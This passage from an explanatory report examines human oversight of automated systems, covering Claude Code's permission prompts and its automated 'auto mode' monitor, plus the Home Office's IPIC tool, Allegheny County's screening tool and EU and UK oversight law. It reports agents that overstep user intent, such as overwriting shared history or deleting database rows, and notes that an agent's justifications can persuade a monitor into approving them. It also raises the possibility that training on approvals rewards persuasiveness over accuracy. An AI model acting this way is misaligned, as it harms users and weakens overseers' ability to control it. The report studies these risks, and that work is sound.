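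Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a nuisance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. These settings also make the 97% a little more surprising. If users have already exempted their most routine commands, and the least patient users no longer see prompts, users should reject the remaining prompts more often than average.

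### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

To find out whether people were reading the permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check.

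The testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands, and the automated check caught 89%. The rest of this table was calculated from the company's counts of the commands caught only by the testers or only by the check.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

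Each session contained one dangerous command, so the test is closer to real work than laboratory experiments in which a quarter or half of the outputs were wrong. The sample is large enough that chance could shift the testers' catch rate by only about 2 percentage points either way.

Testers caught about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers. Each tester saw only one planted command, and someone who approves everything quickly is more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt than someone who reads each one. A better test would give everyone the same number of prompts and place the dangerous one at random. Whatever the cause, 5% is very low, since ordinary users reject about 3% of commands and would catch about 3% of the dangerous ones even if they rejected at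 random.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so their sensitivity is uncertain. If they rejected 3%, as ordinary users do, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their response criterion c about 1.5. They would then be worse at telling bad outputs from good than any of the three operators in the worked example on benefit claims, and about as reluctant to reject outputs as the most lenient one. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two groups, and ordinary users reject commands for reasons other than danger.

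The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second line of defense. If either a tester or the automated check could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the check alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the check allowed, compared with 15% of those that it blocked, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognize.

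The test setting may have lowered the detection rate. The testers had no codebase of their own at risk, so the cost-benefit account would predict little checking. Professional testers may also have less programming experience than typical users of a coding agent, which would make dangerous commands harder for them to recognize. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Programmers working on their own projects may well catch more than 13.6%, but they would have to do several times better to match the automated check.

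Anthropic also has evidence from real work, though it is harder to interpret. In May and June 2026, the company examined sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A language model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

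Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also depend on what the safety system flags. If it flagged more trivial incidents in sessions with the automated check, the share of severe ones would fall even if the sessions were no safer. The number of severe incidents per thousand sessions in each mode would be more convincing.

### Handing the check to software

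Anthropic calls its automated check auto mode. A language model reviews the agent's riskier actions in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, and if that flags the action, it reasons step by step. Before the August test, Anthropic measured both stages on the 10,000 employee actions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Overstepping actions missed | Ordinary actions blocked | d′ | c |
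|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% | 3.6 | 0.8 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. The second stage made the check much less likely to block an action, but better at telling the two kinds apart. With only 52 cases, the true share of misses could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The model that checks the agent's commands receives only those commands and the user's messages. Anthropic removes the rest so that explanations from the agent, such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", can't lead the model to approve something it shouldn't. When Anthropic left in the agent's messages and the results of its earlier commands, the check performed worse on the overstepping cases. This doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, and the reviewer was a language model, but the persuasion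 account would predict the same result for a person. A prompt that showed the user's original request beside the command, without the agent's justification, would be worth testing on people.

The misses also suggest how a person could help. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the check recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows much better than any software whether she meant that. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people at work do catch such errors. Because the planted commands were obviously dangerous, a test built from them may understate what users know about their own intentions.

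People could also concentrate on the doubtful cases. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous, and the check misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it would block about 8 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. About one in six of those 48 would be dangerous, so someone who reviewed only them would have much more reason to read each one, but would never see the two dangerous actions the check missed. Claude Code's auto mode works partly like this. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for manual approval.

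Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, has a commercial interest in these findings. It reports that auto mode users among its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests (code changes submitted for review). On August 14, 2026, a week after publishing the test, it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

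The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide to dismiss over who measured it or where, and it is good evidence that asking for approval of every command is a weak safeguard against rare dangers. The evidence that auto mode causes less harm in normal work is weaker, because it comes mostly from the flagged sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and it conceded in its earlier article that auto mode may be a step back for anyone who reads every command carefully. The planted-command test suggests that few people read that carefully, at least when the dangerous command looks like the fifty before it.

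### Explaining a rejection at the Home Office

Approving or rejecting a command in Claude Code takes about one click. Rejection takes more work in Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool used by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. IPIC recommends what immigration enforcement staff should do next, and Eastern Eye reports that it has operated since 2019–20.

The fullest official description of IPIC is in *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on a dispute over access to documents. The ICO regulates data protection and freedom of information in the UK. The Home Office told the regulator that IPIC applies what the department calls business rules and is not a trained model. These rules include or exclude records according to set conditions and recommend an action to consider. The results appear in order of priority, and a caseworker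 accepts a recommendation if the action is appropriate and rejects it if not.

Privacy International, a British campaign group, spent a year requesting documents about the tool. According to its *Automating the hostile environment* (October 2024), officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that heavy targets and a backlog of cases give officials a strong incentive to approve recommendations without looking at them critically.

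The cost-benefit account shows how this could happen without anyone being lazy. Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong, a caseworker considers an accepted error as bad as losing 30 minutes of work, and a 2-minute check finds every error. Checking saves her an average of 0.10 × 30 = 3 minutes per case, which is more than the check takes. If each rejection also takes 10 minutes to write up, the saving falls to 0.10 × (30 − 10) = 2 minutes, which only offsets the time spent checking. Her response criterion rises, and she may stop checking altogether.

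A department could have good reasons for such a rule. Written explanations show managers which business rules produce bad recommendations, and having to write them discourages officials from overriding sound recommendations on a whim. The department could keep most of these benefits with fewer drawbacks by offering a short list of common reasons, or by asking for a sentence on every decision. Officials also have more time to undo a rejection than an acceptance, which is harder to judge because it may simply reflect that an accepted recommendation moves on to the next step.

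The Home Office told the regulator that it encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate and sets no targets for how many they accept. After accepting a recommendation, an official must still enter the action in the main casework systems for it to take effect. The department also said that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant, and that it checks its data and rules each year on a random sample. These safeguards are relevant, but none removes the difference in effort. Even without a target, staff can come to favor whichever choice is quicker, and entering an action in a second system checks the recommendation only if the official reconsiders it there.

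The two sides also disagree about what the tool recommends. The Home Office says the tool only suggests which cases to take up next, and never whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International points to training materials that mention recommendations about bail conditions, removals from the country and the settlement scheme for EU citizens. The ICO accepted the Home Office's description when it ruled that the department could withhold documents, but it did not decide whether the tool complied with data protection law.

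Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, submitted to the regulator on August 18, 2025, alleges, among other things, that human review is inadequate and that some decisions may in effect be fully automated. The complaint also covers a second tool, used in quarterly reviews of whether migrants on bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. Reviewers can accept or reject its recommendation, which is usually to continue the tag or switch to a device that the person doesn't wear. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, the tool also calculates a "harm score" that sets the minimum time on a tag, and no person adequately reviews that score. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* cites Home Office figures of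 more than 1,700 quarterly reviews over 80 days in 2023.

Computer Weekly reported that the information commissioner was investigating the claims, but described no steps the regulator had taken. Privacy International asked for an enforcement notice ordering the Home Office to stop using both tools, and said it expected the regulator at least to make sure they complied with the law. The group's accounts of the complaint don't mention a decision.

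The released documents are good evidence of how the Home Office designed IPIC, but they don't establish how caseworkers behave. Neither side has published the share of recommendations that staff accept, or how many of the accepted ones were wrong. Officials may reject many recommendations despite the extra writing this requires. The department could check by having a second official decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendations, then comparing those decisions with the recommendations the first official accepted and rejected.

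Even a diligent caseworker may have no independent information to check a recommendation against. Privacy International notes that Home Office records have listed the wrong name, photograph or immigration status for thousands of people. If a rule recommends enforcement because of a wrong status, a caseworker who checks the same record will see the same wrong status, so she needs a source that doesn't contain the error.

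### Overriding a wrong score in Allegheny County

Older research from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, shows what people can do when they have such a source. The county's hotline workers take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which reports to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that used county records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. It mainly predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. The highest scores led to an investigation by default, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval.

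*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) draws on a period when a software fault miscalculated some of a model's inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later compared these scores with the ones the model should have produced. The errors resembled those planted in an experiment, but they were unintentional and occurred in cases involving real families.

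Workers were less likely to follow a displayed score when it was wrong. If they had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated reports displaying, for example, a score of 8 equally often, whether the correct score was 8 or 16. They had not ignored the tool in general, because their decisions changed after the county introduced it. They also departed from wrong scores when doing so required a supervisor's approval, so although extra effort may discourage people from overriding a system, it didn't stop workers who had grounds to do so.

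The most likely explanation is that the fault affected the model's inputs but not the workers' own sources. The workers had heard what the caller said, which the model did not use, and they could look up a family's history in the county's records. A score of 8 would look odd to someone who had just read about several earlier investigations. The workers were in the same position as a caseworker who has the disability letter on her desk when the system returns "not allowed".

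In the study, a score was "wrong" if it differed from what the model would have shown without the fault, but even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction. Workers who moved toward the corrected score were probably using some of the same information as the model, which doesn't prove that they made the best decision for the child.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) watched the county's hotline workers use the tool and interviewed them about it. The workers had little official information about which facts raised or lowered a score, so they learned by comparing scores with what they knew of each family, discussing surprising scores with colleagues and sometimes trying to guess a score before seeing it. Over many calls, they formed beliefs about what affected the scores, such as the number of people named in a report or a family's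 long history with public services.

Workers used these beliefs to decide when to distrust the model. It did not use the allegation, so a minor complaint about a family with a long record could produce a high score, and a frightening report about a family unknown to the county could produce a low one. In such cases, workers relied less on the score and more on the call. This is close to what Lee and See call functional specificity, because workers trusted the model's summary of the past more than its assessment of the present. The understanding account predicts that people learn this kind of thing from explanations, but these workers learned some of it from seeing only a score.

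Workers couldn't easily tell whether the lessons they had drawn were correct. A worker who closed a report despite a high score might never learn what happened to the child. A model's prediction can be right even if it leaves out the allegation, because a family's history may predict removal better than a caller's account does. Workers who routinely discounted high scores in minor cases may therefore have rejected some sound predictions.

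Some disagreements were about time frame rather than accuracy. The model predicted outcomes over the next two years, while workers were trying to decide whether a child was safe now. A high score and a decision not to investigate could both be reasonable, so it would be a mistake to count every such override as underreliance. An agency has to decide what the score should predict before it can measure whether staff rely on it appropriately.

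Workers also described organizational pressure to follow the score. Disagreeing with it could draw a supervisor's attention in a way that agreeing did not, and some worried about overriding the tool too often. A worker who expects to defend only her disagreements has a reason to disagree only in the clearest cases, regardless of what the on-screen form requires her to write.

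## Meaningful human control as a philosophical and legal standard

The Allegheny County workers who overrode wrong scores had real influence over what happened to families. A caseworker with half a minute per file may have very little, even though she can also reject the software's output. Philosophers and lawmakers have tried to define this difference because an organization can easily put a person's name on a decision that its software has effectively made.

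### From weapons to benefit claims

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, popularized it in 2013, shortly before governments began discussing such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. In a 2016 briefing for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained that the word "meaningful" matters because someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer signals, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense.

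The European Parliament took a similar position on military AI in 2021, as Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi describe in *Better together?* (2025), an article on the EU's oversight rules. Human control mattered there largely because it kept some person accountable for deaths. The debate has since widened to civilian systems that could harm people's rights, where the person overseeing the system decides whether to accept its output, not whether to fire a weapon.

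### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the standard its best-known definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted it from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control what they do partly by responding to reasons. The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system's behavior to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

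In the travel claim, the reason for the deduction is that a disabled person can't spend the same money on both treatment and food. A system that tracked this reason would output "allowed" with the disability letter in the file and "not allowed" without it. The system in the example outputs "not allowed" either way, so it fails to track the reason even when its output is right. An agency therefore can't tell whether a system tracks a reason by checking outputs one at a time. It has to edit files and compare the outputs, as in the tests of faithfulness. Adding the letter should change the output, and changing the applicant's name should not.

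The condition does not specify whose reasons count. A manager may want to clear a backlog, and a system that quickly denied every doubtful claim would track that reason well. The law mostly determines which reasons should govern benefits decisions, but the question is harder for content moderation, where a platform writes its own rules.

Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is competent. Suppose the developer knows the tool is unreliable on disability but doesn't know the county runs it on case files. The county's manager knows how staff use it but doesn't know about the weakness, and the caseworker who signs the denial knows neither. Together they know enough to prevent the mistake, but no single person does. The county could fix this by appointing a policy officer who sees the error rate for each type of claim and can switch the tool off for medical deductions.

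Neither condition requires a person to approve every decision. A well-tested system under such an officer might meet both without a caseworker reading each file. Having someone sign every file might not be enough to meet either one. A well-calibrated operator is therefore only one way to achieve meaningful control.

For software agents, tracking depends on what people write down beforehand. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a human assistant learns many of an employer's aims through experience and conversation. An agent needs those aims stated explicitly, in a form it can follow and the employer can inspect later. The coding agent that took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history had no such statement to follow.

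Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned tracking and tracing into four design properties in *Meaningful human control* (2022). The system should have explicit limits on the situations it handles, so a county might let it process rent but send medical deductions to staff. The system and its operator should have compatible representations of the task. Theirs would be incompatible if the caseworker thought the system had searched the file for disability benefits when it had only read the applicant's age. A person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. Finally, the system's actions should be clearly linked to people who are aware of their responsibility, for example by a record of who approved its use on medical deductions.

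An auditor could check the limits and the approval records from documents alone. She would have to talk to caseworkers and watch them work to find out what they believe about the system, or whether they have enough time and authority.

### What the reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what the person doing the review needs in order to do that. She must have an action available that can prevent the harm, know about the danger and which action would work, be able to choose that action and carry it out, and want to do so.

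| Condition | How review of the travel claim could fail | Closest requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She rejects the denial, but the payment system has already processed it | Ability to override an output or stop the system |
| Epistemic access (relevant knowledge) | She can't open the disability letter | Understanding the system and interpreting its output |
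| Self-control | After fifty similar files, she can't keep her attention on the next one | Partly covered by awareness of automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | Her bonus depends on how many files she closes | No direct equivalent |

On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. Sterz and colleagues therefore sum up effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. So if the county hides the letter from the caseworker, she isn't responsible for the wrong denial, even though she signed it.

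The conditions help diagnose problems, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that oversight works. Sterz and colleagues say that a reviewer has enough knowledge if she knows enough to achieve her objectives. An agency needs to find out whether she knows enough, which requires measuring how many wrong outputs she rejects and how many right ones she accepts. A caseworker could pass every item on a checklist of training, access and authority and still be poor at telling right outputs from wrong ones (a low d′).

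Some measures also help with one condition but hurt another. Sterz and colleagues expect reviewers who feel accountable to pay closer attention, but warn that reviewers who must file a report after each override may stop overriding. The Home Office interface carries this risk. Intentions are the hardest condition to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a motivating job makes good intentions more likely, although no design can rule out bad ones.

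### The EU's requirements

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include tools for deciding eligibility for public benefits, but the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention content moderation or coding agents. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, reviewers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system safely. The developer can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the organization that uses it.

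These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as benefits, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027, partly because technical standards were late. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A benefits agency that adopts a tool in November 2027 could have almost three years before Article 14 applies to it.

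Article 14 is unusual in naming a psychological bias, but awareness of a bias is a modest goal. A warning about automation bias may change how readily a caseworker accepts the system's recommendations without improving her ability to tell correct ones from incorrect ones. Article 14 also doesn't mention underreliance. A team could be fully aware of automation bias and still cause households to lose their benefits by rejecting a third of correct approvals.

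Responsibility for the conditions of review is also split between the developer, who controls the screen, and the agency, which controls the caseworker's quota and the length of her shift. A separate article requires the agency to give reviewers competence, training, authority and support. Corrêa and colleagues still find too little in the Act about oversight by organizations, or about how long oversight should last. They saw the Act's AI literacy requirement as a partial answer to reviewers' lack of knowledge. The 2026 regulation weakened that requirement. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now they must take measures to support it.

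In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes practical failures that a formal check could miss, though the paper is not a legal interpretation. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the advisers had causal power formally but not in practice.

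The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time and ensuring they don't fear consequences for overriding the system. It also proposes that organizations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the process is automated and apply the safeguards for automated processes. This would remove the incentive to call a system "advisory" just because a person gives the final approval.

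EU data protection law already points in that direction. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A bank therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the formal decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

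### Meaningful involvement in the UK

UK law uses human involvement mainly to decide which rules apply. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. When such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the organization must provide safeguards. These rules took effect on February 5, 2026. Draft guidance from the regulator (the ICO), *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), covers four of the safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. The ICO, as quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

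An agency therefore can't avoid the safeguards by having someone sign decisions without reading them. But if it admits its decisions are automated, it can often keep making them that way, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. A wrongly denied applicant gets a human review only if she asks for one, so this protection doesn't help people who don't understand the denial or assume it must be right.

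What counts as meaningful is still partly unsettled. An ICO impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that organizations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* reports that the consultation on the draft guidance closed on May 29, 2026. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect until 2027.

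In October 2026 the regulator also asked for evidence about AI agents. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), it suggested registering an owner, a set purpose and set permissions for each agent. This resembles tracing, provided that the owner understands the agent. The regulator also cited human approval of high-risk actions as an emerging safeguard. The test with planted commands suggests that such approvals should be rare.

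### Rules that assume too much of people

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) challenges this whole approach. Green reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without a person, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. All are based on the assumption that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that the evidence doesn't support this assumption, so the policies fail to protect the public.

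He also argues that requirements for human review can do harm. A government that promises human review can adopt a flawed algorithm more easily, because it can answer critics with that promise instead of fixing the algorithm. Officials and vendors can also blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. On this view, a rule that sounds protective may leave people worse off than an admission that nobody can reliably check the system.

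Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how human control can fail. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when they didn't match. Its main fault was unsound calculations, but human review also failed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because management set volume targets.

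Green's claim about human ability is too broad if it means that people can never oversee algorithms effectively. Allegheny County's workers partly corrected for wrong scores, and ordinary users who saw arguments for several legal provisions usually chose the right one when the AI was wrong. The workers had their own information, and the users had a screen that showed the alternatives. The evidence supports the narrower claim that lawmakers can't assume a person will catch errors just because a rule requires her to review them.

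The claim about legitimacy is plausible but harder to test, because it depends on what governments would do without the promise of human review. The promise does harm if they would otherwise abandon flawed systems. But if they would run the same systems with no review, weak review might still catch a few errors. The UK's new rules make the second possibility realistic, since an organization can now automate more decisions openly and let people challenge them afterwards.

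Spatola (2026) sees the same danger in the United States, where states including Maryland and Texas are writing rules for public-sector AI. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, he warns policymakers not to confuse human presence with human judgment. An agency can show that it disclosed a system, assessed it and assigned a reviewer without knowing whether the reviewer can detect a failure.

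### The operator takes the blame

That reviewer may take the blame when the system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest an automated system can protect the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where people and machines shared control but public attention fell on the operators.

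In a more recent case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS notes that US investigators criticized both her distraction and Uber's failure to make sure she stayed attentive. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bears some of the blame, because she had a brake pedal and a duty to watch the road. But Uber had given her a monotonous task at which people predictably fail, and only she faced criminal punishment.

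Corrêa and colleagues explain that human overseers are attractive partly because the law can hold them liable, which it can't do with software. But Elish's argument shows that if liability is the goal, an agency can achieve it with an operator who controls almost nothing. On a careless reading, a caseworker's signature would likewise satisfy the tracing condition, because it leads back to a person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this by requiring that the person understand the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that her responsibility must not exceed her ability and authority.

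Operators may sense the mismatch themselves. In an experiment on a simulated drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than people who had one. Although these feelings don't establish who was responsible, the finding suggests that blaming powerless operators won't make them more careful. The cost-benefit account predicts that people will check carefully if they feel the loss and can do something about it.

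### Proving that oversight works, or moving it elsewhere

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify that decision and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the plan.

Suppose a law required reviewers to catch at least 60% of wrong denials. An agency could test this by planting 100 realistic wrong denials in a trial queue. If reviewers caught 70, the true rate would probably be between about 60% and 78%, so the agency would only just pass. The law would also need to limit how many correct outputs reviewers reject. The result would not stay valid indefinitely, because a new model may make different errors, and people who are alert in a two-week trial may not be alert a year later.

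Agencies that object to the cost of this could use the same evidence to judge whether review is worth paying for. If caseworkers catch few errors and reject many right outputs, the agency might do more good by spending the money on improving the system or hearing appeals.

Institutions can also look for patterns that no individual reviewer can see, such as the discrimination that the Joint Research Centre's professionals failed to filter out. The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that overseers may be mistaken or biased. The proposal includes fixed terms for overseers, decisions by more than one person, the right to go to court, and published tests of how well the oversight performs.

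Having two people review a decision is the simplest version. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, the AI Act requires at least two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement and border agencies can be exempt.

A second reviewer helps less than one might hope. The operator of interface A caught 40% of wrong outputs and rejected 5% of right ones. If two such operators worked independently, and the agency rejected any output that either rejected, they would catch about 13 of the 20 wrong outputs instead of 8. They would also reject about 8 of the 80 right ones instead of 4, so total mistakes would fall only from 16 to 15. Two people who read the same three sentences about age are also likely to miss the same letter. If the second sees that the first has approved the file, she may check it less carefully.

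Sample audits have a different weakness, which is that they usually take place after the decision and don't directly benefit people whose files aren't in the sample. Institutional control therefore works best for repeated faults, which an agency can fix for everyone. The agency still needs someone who can recognize when an individual file is unusual.

### Designing agents around the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight of AI agents fails partly because doing it makes people worse at it. Someone who approves an agent's steps all day gets less practice at the underlying task, pays less attention and loses track of what the agent is doing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar irony in 1983, in which automation takes over routine work and leaves people out of practice for the rare emergencies they must still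 handle.

Mitchell and colleagues describe another risk, specific to systems that learn from users' behavior. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training will reward whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The system could become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, even if no developer intended this. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and doesn't measure it in a deployed system.

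They propose changes to both the software and the job. An agent should stop for approval only where a decision needs human judgment, and should group related actions so the user can evaluate them as a unit. Software can check properties that need no judgment. Employers should schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the task without AI, and remove targets that reward volume. They should also plant known errors, and give a reviewer who misses them a break or more training. The person who checks an output should not benefit from its approval.

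Some of these measures could backfire. Recording how long each review takes might reveal fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is also workplace surveillance. A caseworker who knows that her employer times her reviews can leave a file open while she does something else. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that users record their own view before they see the agent's, but deciding first did not reliably protect participants in the experiments on student records and heart sounds.

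The evidence that oversight damages people's abilities is still thin. It includes developers' own accounts and early findings of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Spatola reports from his own research that tools that give direct answers were associated with growing reliance, and that people then missed even the tools' obvious errors. Mitchell and colleagues' practical case for giving people fewer and better-chosen decisions doesn't depend on lasting damage, because it also holds if people merely get bored and tired.

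They also respond to the objection that better explanations and reasoning traces will solve the problem. They grant that explanations help, but argue that people need attention and skill to use them, and long sessions wear down both. An explanation can't make up for a reviewer's lack of expertise to judge it, or for a quota that leaves no time to read it. This fits the cost-benefit account, in which a clear explanation makes checking easier but doesn't change what the employer rewards.

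### Whether a right to an explanation is enough

The law also gives people a right to explanations of decisions that affect them. For many high-risk decisions, Article 86 of the AI Act entitles them to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitles people to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough.

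| Standard | What an explanation to the applicant contributes |
|---|---|
| Tracking | Nothing directly, because the system responds to the same facts as before. Appeals may reveal which facts it ignores |
| Tracing | It may show which agency is answerable, but not that anyone there understands the system |
| Sterz and colleagues' conditions | It gives knowledge to the applicant, while the reviewer's knowledge, power, attention and motives stay the same |
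| Article 14 of the AI Act | It doesn't meet the duty, which concerns the people overseeing the system |
| UK safeguards | It can satisfy the duty to provide information, but not the other three safeguards |

An explanation to the applicant therefore satisfies none of these standards of control. The same explanation would improve the reviewer's epistemic access only if it let her check the output. The EDPS lists the belief that explanations improve oversight as a flawed assumption, although it also recommends explainable systems. It cites an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations made their choices less accurate.

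The applicant knows his own circumstances better than the caseworker does. The man who claimed the travel costs knows that he receives disability payments, even if nobody opens the letter. But the three sentences he would receive deal only with his age, so he may conclude that the denial is correct. If the notice also listed the disability benefits that would qualify him, he could see the mistake at once.

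A right to an explanation is thus much more useful if the agency has to state every route to eligibility and what it found about each. Even then, it protects only people who read the notice and have the time and confidence to appeal. It also does little about errors in the applicant's favor. Someone whose benefit is too high has no reason to question the explanation, and may have to repay the money when the agency finds the mistake.
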